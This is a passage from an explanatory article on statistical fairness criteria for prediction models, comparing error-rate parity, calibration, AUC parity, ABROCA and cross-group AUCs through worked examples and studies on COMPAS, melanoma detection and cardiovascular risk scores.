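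The ratio is a poor guide to the trade-off a decision-maker intended. In the parole example, the FPR and FNR were identical for women and men, and the ratio rose from 1:1 for women to 2:1 for men only because more of the men failed. The imaginary traffic officer is a clearer example. Searching everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband means accepting up to nine fruitless searches to find one more offender, whatever the driver's race. With 100 drivers of each type, the officer misses one offender of each race and makes 25 fruitless searches of white drivers and 50 of Black drivers, so the ratios of misses to fruitless searches are 1:25 and 1:50. The trade-off depends on borderline cases, where moving the threshold would change the decision, but the ratio includes every error, even those far from the threshold.

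### Errors or calibration?

Zafar and colleagues count differences in FDR and FOR as disparate mistreatment because both rates measure wrong classifications, and because the right denominator for an error rate depends on whom the errors harm. Their opening example is a difference between races in how often police stops uncover a weapon, which is a gap in FDR. On this view, ProPublica and Northpointe were both testing for disparate mistreatment.

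Other authors group these criteria with calibration. Zeng and colleagues classify predictive parity as a measure of "sufficiency", as opposed to separation. Sufficiency requires that

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, G) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ),

so that once we know someone's classification, their group tells us nothing more about the true outcome. Equalized odds has Y and Ŷ the other way round. Calibration within groups also concerns the outcome given the prediction, but uses the score instead of the yes-or-no label. Mayson treats it as another name for predictive parity, and even Zafar and colleagues write that calibration "essentially measures" the FDR and FOR.

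Calibration and equal FDRs are closely related, but a classifier can have one without the other. The traffic officer's estimates are perfectly calibrated (for example, drivers with an estimated 75% chance of carrying contraband carry it 75% of the time), yet the FDR is 25% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. Calibration compares people with the same score, whereas the FDR averages over everyone above the threshold, and one group may have more people far above it. Conversely, if a model gives a score of 0.9 to everyone it flags, but only 60% of those flagged in each group are positive, its FDRs are equal but its scores are badly calibrated.

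The case for grouping them with calibration is stronger because it reflects how the criteria behave. As in the parole example, a difference in base rates alone can create a gap in FDR or FOR between groups with identical FPR and FNR.

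## AUC parity: equal ranking quality within each group

AUC parity requires the AUC to be the same in every group, where each group's AUC compares its positives only with its own negatives. It concerns how well the score ranks people, whereas most of the criteria so far apply to decisions and so need a threshold.

Let S₁ be the score of a random positive from group g, and S₀ the score of a random negative from the same group. Then

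AUC(g) = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀),

and AUC parity requires AUC(A) = AUC(B). Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, call this "intra-group pairwise" fairness, because both people in every pair come from the same group. Related criteria pair people from different groups.

When there are more than two groups, a common summary is the AUC gap, the highest group AUC minus the lowest. Four groups with AUCs of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.71 have a gap of 0.11. *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) recommends the measure to teams trying to raise maths achievement in low-income middle schools. The groups may overlap, so a team can compare girls, Black pupils and Black girls at once. The gap measures only the largest disparity and isn't enough to identify its cause.

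A small AUC gap does not show that a model ranks well. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 in every group, so their gap is zero. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making medical classifiers fairer. They therefore required each method to reduce the AUC gap without lowering overall performance by more than a preset margin. Several models with the smallest gaps failed because they had become worse at ranking patients overall.

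*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from comparing rules for choosing which extra facts to collect about people. One rule picked whatever would most reduce the difference in AUC between two groups. Another picked whatever would most raise the AUC of the group that currently had the lower AUC. On data about reoffending and hospital readmission, the two rules were about equally fair, but the second led to far more accurate predictions.

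### Why compare AUCs

The AUC is convenient when nobody has chosen a threshold yet, or when several managers in a firm use different ones. Fong and colleagues add that many decisions have more than two possible results. If a bank charges a different interest rate for each credit score level, for example, no single pair of error rates describes how the score affects its customers.

Unlike accuracy, the AUC also doesn't depend mechanically on the base rate. The eight people in the ROC example from the first section had 12 of 16 pairs in the right order, an AUC of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.75, the classifier labels six of the eight correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Adding a second copy of each negative gives 32 pairs, of which 24 are in the right order, so the AUC is still 0.75. But the classifier now labels 10 of 12 people correctly, so its accuracy rises to 83% although it is no better at telling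 positives from negatives.

This works because the copies have the same scores as the originals. Two real groups with different base rates may also differ in how the classifier scores their positives and negatives, and then their AUCs can differ.

### The "accuracy equity" defence of COMPAS

In 2016, Northpointe argued that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race, because its AUCs for Black and white defendants were similar. The company called this "accuracy equity", which is easy to confuse with equal accuracy.

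ProPublica's published counts allow a rough check of the claim. A yes-or-no label is a score with only two values, so many pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, which equals balanced accuracy. The higher-risk label has an AUC of 0.636 for Black defendants and 0.644 for white defendants. The full ten-point score ranks people more finely, so its AUCs would normally be higher.

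The label therefore separates future reoffenders from other defendants about equally well within each race, and not very well in either. This is compatible with the unequal false positive rates that ProPublica found. The ROC points for Black defendants (0.45, 0.72) and white defendants (0.23, 0.52) could lie on nearly the same curve, with the same threshold falling further along it for Black defendants.

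Northpointe's finding is relevant to the suspicion that COMPAS works only for white defendants, but it doesn't answer ProPublica's complaint. A defendant who would not reoffend can still be jailed because their score is above the threshold, even if most reoffenders of the same race score higher.

Mayson lists AUC parity as a criterion separate from equal error rates and predictive parity, and notes that developers of risk assessment tools often use it to claim "race neutrality". She describes the AUC as the chance of correctly ordering any two people selected at random, but it covers only pairs of one positive and one negative. It therefore doesn't measure whether the tool can tell a fairly risky defendant from a very risky one when the police later rearrest both.

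### Equal areas under different curves

Two groups with equal AUCs can still have different FNRs, even if a shared threshold gives them the same FPR. In an example from Vogel and colleagues, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold, and a positive is someone who would repay. People who would default have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but people who would repay do not. In group 0, most people who would repay score above 0.8 and a few score very low. In group 1, none of them score below 0.5, and their scores are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1.

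The two AUCs are equal because group 0's many high scores make up for its few very low ones. A cautious bank that set its threshold at 0.85 would refuse 30% of the creditworthy applicants in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1.

The FNRs are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where both are 20%. The FPR there is about 25%, which Vogel and colleagues think may be more than the bank can afford. This figure is the share of bad borrowers who would get a loan, although they describe it as the probability of default. If 90% of applicants were creditworthy, only about 3% of the loans would end in default.

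If the two groups' ROC curves are continuous, equal AUCs guarantee that the curves meet somewhere between their endpoints. Let D(x) be the height of one curve minus the height of the other at an FPR of x. If the curves never met between the endpoints, D would never be zero there and, being continuous, could not change sign. One curve would then be higher at every FPR between 0 and 1, so its AUC would be larger.

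Where the two groups' ROC curves meet, the groups can have the same FPR and the same TPR. But this point can't be located from the AUC, and it may be at an FPR that no bank or court would accept. In the credit example, one threshold reaches it for both groups because the defaulters, who are the negatives, have identical scores in each group. If their scores differed between groups, each group would need its own threshold.

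Separation would solve the problem, but Vogel and colleagues warn that requiring it often ruins the ranking. They instead propose matching the groups' score distributions, separately for positives and negatives, at a few points in the range where the decision-maker expects to set the threshold. If the distributions have no very flat or steep stretches, a close match at several nearby points also limits how much the distributions differ between those points.

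Vogel and colleagues tested this on COMPAS data with a small neural network. Without a constraint, the network made more ranking errors about Black defendants who did not reoffend. They first equalised an AUC that compares each group's negatives with the positives of both groups. This made the AUCs very similar, but the network still made slightly more errors about Black non-reoffenders in the top quarter of the scores, where a court might set its threshold for refusing bail. Matching the distributions at two points in that quarter made the curves essentially equal there, with little loss of ranking quality. The same approach worked on census data about income, but with a more noticeable loss of ranking quality.

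### Measuring the area between the curves

Another repair is to measure how far apart the curves are. Josh Gardner, Christopher Brooks and Ryan Baker proposed the Absolute Between-ROC Area, or ABROCA, in 2019 for models that predict how students will do. It is

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx,

where x runs from 0 to 1. The absolute value prevents a region where group A's curve is higher from cancelling one where group B's is higher.

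To illustrate the difference, let group C be the eight people from the first section. Group D has four negatives with the same scores as group C's, but its positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.1. The area under each group's curve has one column per negative, and the table compares these columns.

| Negative's score | Column height, group C | Column height, group D | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
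| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The AUC is 0.75 in both groups, so the AUC gap is zero, but ABROCA is 0.125. At a threshold of 0.72, the classifier correctly classifies three of the four positives in group D and two of the four in group C, with no false positives in either group. At a threshold of 0.25, it correctly classifies all four positives in group C and still three in group D.

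ABROCA doesn't indicate which group is worse off, or at which thresholds. It also gives equal weight to every part of the FPR range, including parts that nobody would use. The cautious bank would learn more by comparing the left-hand ends of the two curves.

### Chance differences in small samples

Chance can make the difference between two AUCs positive or negative, but ABROCA is never negative, and chance differences between the curves add to it wherever they occur. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated two equally large groups with the same true ROC curve and an AUC of 0.8, so the correct ABROCA was zero. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

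| People in the test data | Median ABROCA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 people, even the lower end of the 95% range was 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that an unbiased model was biased. The problem was worse when 90% of the people belonged to one group or had the same outcome, and worst when both were true. When the true AUCs were far apart, ABROCA settled close to the difference between them, so comparing the AUCs would have been enough. ABROCA is most useful when the AUCs are similar and the curves cross, which is also when chance inflates it most.

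*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) proposed a test that accounts for this inflation. The test randomly shuffles the group labels many times and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values exceed the real value, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real value.

The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 people in the test set, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference only if the difference was 0.1 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 people. When 90% of people were in one group or one outcome class, the test often missed even a difference of 0.1 in a test set of 2,000. Test sets in higher education research rarely exceed that size, so many findings that a model is fair may just reflect a lack of data.

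In both sets of simulations, the ROC curves differ only as much as their AUCs do. The simulations measure how often ABROCA raises a false alarm and how well it detects a difference in AUC, but not how well it detects curves that cross and have equal areas under them, which is what it was invented to do.

The AUC gap is also unreliable when groups are small. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested a melanoma detector called ADAE on 603 images of skin lesions. Its AUC ranged from 0.831 for one skin type to 0.947 for another, a gap of 0.116. But the group with the highest AUC had only 22 lesions, three of them melanomas. With 57 pairs of a melanoma and a non-melanoma to rank, one more misordered pair would have lowered the AUC by almost 0.02. Without this group, the gap falls to 0.040. The more small groups an auditor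 includes, the more likely one of them is to have an extreme AUC by chance.

### Equal ranking with scores that mean different things

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, so equal AUCs don't show that a score means the same thing in each group. Suppose a model gives every patient a correct estimate of their risk of cancer, and someone then halves all the women's scores. The women's AUC stays the same, but a score of 0.2 now means a 20% risk for a man and a 40% risk for a woman. A doctor who orders a biopsy for everyone above 0.3 would miss women whose risk is as high as 60%.

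Dominique and colleagues added a calibration test to their AUC comparisons for this reason. They tested ADAE, which had won an international competition in 2020, along with two runners-up and a simpler baseline model, on the competition's 10,982 test images, which included 261 melanomas. They compared men with women within each of two age bands.

| ADAE's AUC | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
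| Under 50 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.44 |
| 50 and over | 0.942 | 0.955 | 0.49 |

Neither difference was statistically significant for this model or the other three. This is weaker evidence of equality than you might expect from the number of images, because only 67 of the melanomas were in people under 50.

The calibration test looks for groups of patients whose predicted risk is too high or too low, without needing a predefined list of groups. It trains additional models to predict each patient's true risk from ADAE's output and facts such as age, sex and the position of the lesion. It then checks, on patients not used to train these models, whether outcomes differ from ADAE's predictions in the direction the models predict. To find out which facts matter, it shuffles each one in turn and measures how much weaker the evidence becomes.

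The test showed that ADAE overestimated the risk for some patients and underestimated it for others. Apart from the predicted risk, age was the most important factor in both directions. Overestimation seemed the bigger problem on the competition images, with a test statistic of 127 compared with 8 for underestimation, although the two statistics came from different numbers of patients. On the 603 images from the other dataset, overestimation and underestimation were about equal.

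These results show that ADAE's scores were miscalibrated, but not by how much. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so with enough data even a trivial error would count as miscalibration. They also did not report how far predicted risk was from actual risk in each age group. A doctor would need that figure to know whether the same score should lead to different advice for a patient of 30 and one of 70.

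Good calibration doesn't guarantee equal AUCs, either. Suppose half the people in one group have a 10% risk and half a 90% risk, while in another group half have a 40% risk and half a 60% risk. A score equal to each person's risk is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and both have a base rate of 50%. Yet the AUC is 0.90 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, because people whose risks are similar are harder to rank.

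## Ranking people from different groups against each other

AUC parity compares people only with members of their own group. Suppose a hospital scores four patients from each of two groups for their risk of a disease.

| | With the disease (positives) | Without it (negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Group B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |

In each group the sick patients outscore the healthy ones, so both AUCs are 1 and AUC parity holds. Yet every healthy patient in A outscores every sick patient in B. If the hospital treats everyone who scores above 0.55, it treats all of A and none of B. Accuracy is 50% in both groups, so equal accuracy also holds. But the FPR is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the FNR is 0 in A and 1 in B.

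Thresholds of 0.75 for A and 0.35 for B would classify all eight patients correctly. The problem is using one threshold, or one queue, for both groups. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, give the example of an emergency room that treats patients in order of predicted risk. When two waiting patients belong to different groups, we can't tell from within-group accuracy whether the sicker one goes first. They add that the order across groups matters most when people compete for something scarce, and less when a clinic can offer a cheap service to everyone who needs it.

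### The four AUCs inside a pooled AUC

If we ignore group membership, the eight patients form 16 pairs of one positive and one negative, and 12 of them are in the right order. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75. It is the average of four AUCs, one for each combination of groups:

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| B | B | 4 of 4 | 1 |
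| A | B | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, named the last two cross-group AUCs, or xAUCs. Let xAUC(g, h) be the chance that a random positive from group g outscores a random negative from group h, with ties counted as half. When g and h are the same group, this is the ordinary within-group AUC. For any number of groups,

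pooled AUC = Σ_g Σ_h a_g · b_h · xAUC(g, h),

where a_g is the share of all positives who belong to group g and b_h is the share of all negatives who belong to group h. Each weight is the share of pairs of that kind, which is a quarter for each of the four kinds above.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) presents the same formula as new, although Kallus and Zhou published it six years earlier. Its example shows that a pooled AUC can also hide poor ranking within a group. One cluster has two positives (0.9 and 0.8) and a negative (0.4), and the other has one positive (0.6) and two negatives (0.7 and 0.3). Eight of the nine positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the pooled AUC is 0.89, but the AUC within the second cluster is only 0.5.

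The within-group AUCs don't determine the pooled AUC, because they leave out every pair that crosses between groups. If the hospital added 0.4 to each score in group B, both within-group AUCs would still be 1, but the pooled AUC would rise from 0.75 to 1. Knowing the pooled AUC as well gives only a weighted sum of the two xAUCs, which isn't enough to tell which one is lower.

The pooled AUC also depends on the mix of groups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that is perfect within every group but puts everyone in one group above everyone in the next, as in the hospital example. This same score has a pooled AUC of 0.75 with two groups of equal size. With ten, it drops to 0.55 because most pairs contain people from different groups. With two groups, one of which makes up 90% of the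 population, it is 0.91.

This can change which of two scores looks better. In another of their examples, one score has the higher AUC in each of three groups and in every mix of two groups, but the lower AUC in an equal mix of all three. They also looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers from a language model, treating four kinds of task as the groups and comparing 35 methods of estimating the model's uncertainty. In 66 comparisons, one method did better than another within all four tasks but worse on some mix of them. All 66 reversals disappeared after they aligned each method's scores across tasks by rank, which suggests that the tasks' different score ranges caused them.

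### Cross-group AUC on real data

The xAUC disparity is the difference between the two directions:

ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A).

For the eight patients, the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value. Kallus and Zhou also define a curve that plots the TPR of one group against the FPR of the other as a shared threshold moves. The area under this curve is the xAUC. Because the threshold is shared, the measure suits decisions where the law forbids a separate threshold for each group.

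Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data. They reversed the usual labels, so a positive is a defendant who did not reoffend and a higher score means a safer person. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). The xAUCs were much further apart. The model ranked a white non-reoffender as safer than a Black reoffender 81% of the time, but a Black non-reoffender as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time. Kallus and Zhou call the people in the second comparison "nearly indistinguishable", which slightly overstates the result, since random ranking would be right 50% of the time.

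A method designed to maximise the AUC gave almost the same result (83% and 60%), so the gap was not specific to logistic regression. The model also rated 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend, an extreme result that the averages do not show.

On data from 4,658 people in the Framingham study, a model that predicted heart disease within ten years had an AUC of 0.768 among men and 0.768 among women. But 80% of the time, a man who developed the disease scored higher than a woman who did not, while 74% of the time, a woman who developed it scored higher than a man who did not. If doctors gave preventive care to the people with the highest scores, they would pass over more of the women who needed it than of the men.

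A simple shift in scores is enough to produce such a gap. If the scores of each group's positives and negatives follow bell curves, then

xAUC(a, b) = Φ((μ_a1 − μ_b0) / √(σ²_a1 + σ²_b0)).

Here μ_a1 and σ_a1 are the mean and standard deviation for group a's positives, μ_b0 and σ_b0 are those for group b's negatives, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose all the standard deviations are 1. Group a's positives average 1 and its negatives 0, while everyone in group b scores half a point lower, so its positives average 0.5 and its negatives −0.5. Both within-group AUCs are 0.76, because the shift lowers group b's positives and negatives equally. But xAUC(a, b) is 0.86 and xAUC(b, a) is 0.64. Kallus and Zhou show that unequal spreads can also make the two xAUCs differ, even when the groups' average scores are the same.

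### Comparing one group with everybody

With k groups there are k² AUCs to examine, 16 for four groups. Several measures reduce this number by comparing each group with everybody.

Borkan and co-authors proposed two cross-group AUCs in 2019 for classifiers that detect toxic comments. Each group is the set of comments that mention a particular identity, and the background is the remaining comments. Background Positive Subgroup Negative (BPSN) AUC compares the group's negatives with the background's positives. It is low when harmless comments that mention the identity get higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that don't. Background Negative Subgroup Positive (BNSP) AUC compares the group's positives with the background's negatives. It is low when toxic comments that mention the identity get lower scores than harmless comments that don't. A low BPSN AUC therefore suggests false positives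 within the group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives.

Beutel and co-authors developed similar criteria for recommender systems in the same year and called them pairwise fairness. Vogel and colleagues restate these criteria in terms of AUCs. Intra-group pairwise fairness becomes AUC parity, inter-group pairwise fairness becomes equality of the two xAUCs, and "pairwise accuracy" becomes equality of the BNSP AUCs.

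Authors differ on whether the background includes the group itself. Vogel and colleagues include it, so their BNSP AUC for group B compares B's positives with the negatives of both groups. Others count only people or comments outside the group as background. For the eight patients, B's BNSP AUC is 0.5 under the first definition and 0 under the second. With only two groups, the second definition adds nothing to the xAUCs, since B's BNSP AUC is then xAUC(B, A). The first definition can hide a cross-group problem when the group is large, because most of the pairs are then within the group.

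The table uses the first definition. The group-level AUC in its last row is a newer measure that counts every pair with at least one person from the group.

| Measure | Positive from | Negative from | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUC | the group | the group | 1 | 1 |
| xAUC | the group | the other group | 1 | 0 |
| BNSP AUC | the group | anyone | 1 | 0.5 |
| BPSN AUC | anyone | the group | 0.5 | 1 |
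| Group-level AUC | at least one of the two from the group | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

BNSP and BPSN rank the groups in opposite orders. Both orders are correct, because B's sick patients score too low to get treatment and A's healthy patients score high enough to get treatment they don't need.

### Five comparisons behind the criteria

Vogel and colleagues showed that all these equalities, apart from the later group-level AUC, are combinations of five elementary comparisons between two groups. Here they are for the eight patients, with A as the first group:

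| | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | P(B negative outscores A negative) − ½ | −½ |
| C₂ | ½ − P(B positive outscores A positive) | ½ |
| C₃ | xAUC(A, A) − xAUC(B, A) | 1 |
| C₄ | xAUC(B, A) − xAUC(A, B) | −1 |
| C₅ | xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, B) | 0 |

The first two comparisons ask whether people with the same true outcome get higher scores in one group. The other three ask how well the score separates positives from negatives when we change the group that one or both of them come from. Each fairness criterion requires some weighted sum of the five to be zero:

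- Equal xAUCs require C₄ = 0.
- AUC parity requires C₃ + C₄ + C₅ = 0, because the cross-group terms cancel and leave xAUC(A, A) − xAUC(B, B).
- Equal BNSP AUCs require b_A·C₃ + b_B·C₅ = 0, where b_A and b_B are the groups' shares of all negatives.
- Equal BPSN AUCs require a_A·C₃ + C₄ + a_B·C₅ = 0, where a_A and a_B are the groups' shares of all positives.

This explains how the eight patients can satisfy AUC parity. C₃ is 1 and C₄ is −1, so two large disparities cancel out.

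The theorem also identifies which equalities between AUCs should count as fairness criteria. An equality belongs to the family exactly when it holds for every score that gives the two groups' positives the same distribution and their negatives the same distribution. This excludes equalities that would force a gap between the groups, such as requiring A's positives to outscore B's positives as often as they outscore A's negatives. If the two groups had identical distributions, A's positives would outscore B's positives half the time. With any useful score, they would outscore A's negatives more often than that, so the score could meet the requirement only by favouring A.

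Separation makes all five comparisons zero, but they can all be zero without separation. Suppose all negatives score 0.1, A's positives all score 0.5, and B's positives are split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Every positive outscores every negative, and a random positive from B outscores a random positive from A half the time, so all five comparisons are zero. But at a threshold of 0.55, the classifier misses all of A's positives and only half of B's.

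### Constraining the curves at chosen points

Vogel and colleagues' alternative, as the previous section mentioned, is to match the groups' score distributions at a few chosen points. To do this, they draw a ROC curve that compares the positives of the two groups with each other, instead of positives with negatives. Take the score that a share α of group A's positives exceed, and plot the share of group B's positives who exceed it. If the two distributions are the same, the curve is the diagonal. The constraint is that the distance from the diagonal,

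Δ(α) = (share of B's positives above that score) − α,

should be close to zero at chosen values of α. A second curve does the same for negatives. During training, the method maximises the pooled AUC minus a penalty for each of these distances, and the size of the penalties sets the balance between ranking quality and fairness.

The COMPAS experiment from the previous section first equalised the BPSN AUCs, then matched the two points α = 1/8 and α = 1/4. The BPSN criterion was chosen because a positive label is unwelcome in this setting, so defendants who would not reoffend are the people most at risk of unfair treatment.

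The census experiment compared men and women, with an income above $50,000 as the positive outcome. Without a constraint, the network was much more likely to rank a low-earning man above a high-earning woman than a low-earning woman above a high-earning man. Equalising the xAUCs corrected this on average but created a small bias against men among the highest scores. High-earning women now tended to score above high-earning men, and low-earning men above low-earning women. Applying the same constraints at 1/8 and 1/4 almost eliminated the differences in the top quarter. Both experiments were done early in this research and used small networks on standard datasets.

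### A single figure per group: the PREVENT study

In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) proposed the group-level AUC as a simpler alternative to a grid of xAUCs. They applied it to PREVENT, an American Heart Association equation that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. The test set contained the health records of 166,088 US patients. Over an average follow-up of seven years, 2,934 of them (1.8%) developed atherosclerotic disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries.

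They also calculated a concordance index (CI), which accounts for when events happen. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event first has the higher predicted risk. The group-level CI, like the group-level AUC, counts all usable pairs with at least one member from the group.

| Patients | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Within-group CI | Group-level CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
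| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Publicly insured | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group figures barely differ by ethnicity or race. The group-level figures do differ, but the two measures put the groups in opposite orders. PREVENT appears to rank Hispanic and Asian patients less accurately than others according to the AUC, and more accurately according to the CI. For publicly insured patients, cross-group comparisons appear to be a strength of the equation according to the AUC and a weakness according to the CI. The study reports both sets of results without explaining the conflict.

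One possible reason is that the two measures use different pairs. The CI can compare two patients who both had an event at different times, but such pairs are rare with so few events. More importantly, it excludes a pair if one patient's records end before the other's event, because nobody knows who would have had an event first. Groups with longer records therefore contribute more pairs. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang and colleagues show that the overall CI is a weighted average of within-group and cross-group CIs, and that the weights depend on how long each group survives and how long researchers follow its members.

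Different weights could in principle reverse the order, but they would have to move the figure for Hispanic patients by 0.13. The within-group AUC and CI for the same patients differ by only 0.002. A shift that large would probably require follow-up to differ greatly between groups.

Another explanation fits the figures better, although the study doesn't confirm it. Suppose Hispanic patients tend to have lower predicted risks than other patients, perhaps because they are younger. Hispanic patients who have an event will then often score below patients from other groups who don't, and Hispanic patients who don't have an event will almost always score below patients from other groups who do. A measure will therefore be low if it relies mainly on the Hispanic patients who have events, and high if it relies mainly on those who don't. The eight hospital patients show the same reversal between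 BNSP and BPSN. The results for publicly insured patients also fit, if these patients tend to have higher predicted risks. However, the published definitions of both group-level measures should include both directions, so if this explanation is right, the calculations did not match the definitions.

Even when calculated correctly, the group-level AUC doesn't distinguish between pairs in which the group's member is the positive and pairs in which they are the negative. Wang and colleagues regard this as a useful simplification, but with only two groups, both groups' figures include the same cross-group pairs. For the eight hospital patients, the group-level AUC is 0.67 in both groups, so it doesn't reveal the disparity it was meant to detect.

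Neither group-level column is therefore good evidence about which patients PREVENT works less well for. *Towards Fair Predictions* reports separate figures for each direction, which are easier to interpret, for men and women in a different sample of about 20,000 patients. The within-group CI for all cardiovascular disease was higher for women (0.825) than for men (0.745). But in pairs of one man and one woman, PREVENT gave the man the higher risk 82% of the time when he had the first event, and gave the woman the higher risk 76% of the time when she did.

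### Gaps that the best possible score would have

If base rates differ, even a score equal to each person's true risk can have a cross-group gap, so a gap doesn't always mean that the score is flawed. Suppose half of group A has a risk of 0.8 and half a risk of 0.4, while half of group B has a risk of 0.6 and half a risk of 0.2, which makes the base rates 60% and 40%. If everyone's score is their true risk, no other score based on the same facts could rank these people better.

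The AUC is 0.71 within each group, but a positive from A outscores a negative from B 89% of the time, while a positive from B outscores a negative from A only 56% of the time. The second figure is lower because many of A's negatives were high-risk people who were lucky, and many of B's positives were moderate-risk people who were unlucky.

Adding 0.2 to every score in group B would nearly close the gap, with xAUCs of 0.67 and 0.75. It would also lower the pooled AUC from 0.75 to 0.70. A person in B with a 60% risk would get the same score as a person in A with an 80% risk, so a hospital with one free bed could no longer tell from their scores which of them needed it more.

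Kallus and Zhou acknowledge the objection that calling such a gap unfair assumes a random innocent person should face the same risk of being misranked whatever their group, even if the groups' base rates differ. This assumption is a moral premise that can't be derived from the xAUC, though someone might well hold it, especially when a high score brings punishment.

This choice arose in *Towards Fair Predictions*, where Wang and colleagues predicted deaths among 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over. When a man died before a woman, a standard model that used sex as an input had given him the higher risk 80% of the time. When a woman died before a man, it had given her the higher risk only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Leaving sex out changed these figures to 64% and 63%, with almost no effect on ranking within each sex. If men really do die sooner than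 women with the same health records, the model without sex looks fairer because it ignores a real difference in risk.

Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs does not reliably fix the problem either. Wang and colleagues altered two blood measurements so that they differed between men and women, then retrained the model without sex as an input. The figures diverged again, to 77% and 46%, because the blood measurements now partly indicated a person's sex.

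Calibration helps to distinguish a flawed score from a real difference in risk. In the hospital example, half of each group is sick, but the average score is 0.75 in A and 0.35 in B. The scores are too high for A and too low for B, and correcting them raises the pooled AUC to 1. The COMPAS model looks more like the example with true risks. Its scores were well calibrated for both races, according to Kallus and Zhou, and recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants. When they stretched the Black defendants' scores to equalize the xAUCs at 0.72, the pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The ranking became only slightly worse, but the same score would no longer correspond to the same recorded risk for Black and white defendants.

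## Which criteria imply, permit or exclude one another

Equalizing the COMPAS model's xAUCs made it lose its calibration. Such a conflict between two criteria can come from a particular dataset or from arithmetic. If it comes from arithmetic, a better model will not remove it.

### What follows from separation

Separation gives every group the same score distribution for positives and the same one for negatives, so any metric that depends only on these two distributions is equal across groups. This includes the FPR and FNR at every shared threshold, as well as the ROC curve and therefore the AUC. A positive from group A paired with a negative from group B has the same score distribution as a positive-negative pair from A, so both xAUCs equal the within-group AUCs, as do the BNSP and BPSN AUCs.

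None of these implications holds in reverse. Equalized odds at one threshold does not guarantee equalized odds at the others. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if a score can take infinitely many values, equal error rates at finitely many thresholds, however many, do not guarantee that the distributions are equal.

AUC parity and equal xAUCs don't imply each other. In the example of the eight hospital patients, both groups had an AUC of 1, but the xAUCs were 1 and 0. The xAUCs can also be equal when the AUCs differ. Suppose all of group A's positives score 0.8 and all its negatives score 0.2. In group B, half the positives and half the negatives score 0.9, and everyone else scores 0.1. Each positive in A outscores half of B's negatives, and half of B's positives outscore every negative in A, so both xAUCs are 0.5. But the AUC is 1 in A and 0.5 in B.

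Even identical ROC curves don't guarantee equal error rates at a shared threshold. The two bell-curve groups from the previous section have the same ROC curve, although one group's scores are half a point lower throughout. At a threshold of 0.5, the higher-scoring group has an FPR and an FNR of 31% each, while the lower-scoring group has an FPR of 16% and an FNR of 50%.

### Equalized odds and accuracy

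Separation doesn't imply equal accuracy, and neither does equalized odds. A group's error rate is p·FNR + (1 − p)·FPR. If both groups have the same FNR and FPR, subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

error(A) − error(B) = (p_A − p_B)(FNR − FPR).

If the classifier misses positives more often than it wrongly flags negatives, it makes more mistakes about the group with more positives. Here is an example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

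| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| FNR | 0.30 | 0.30 |
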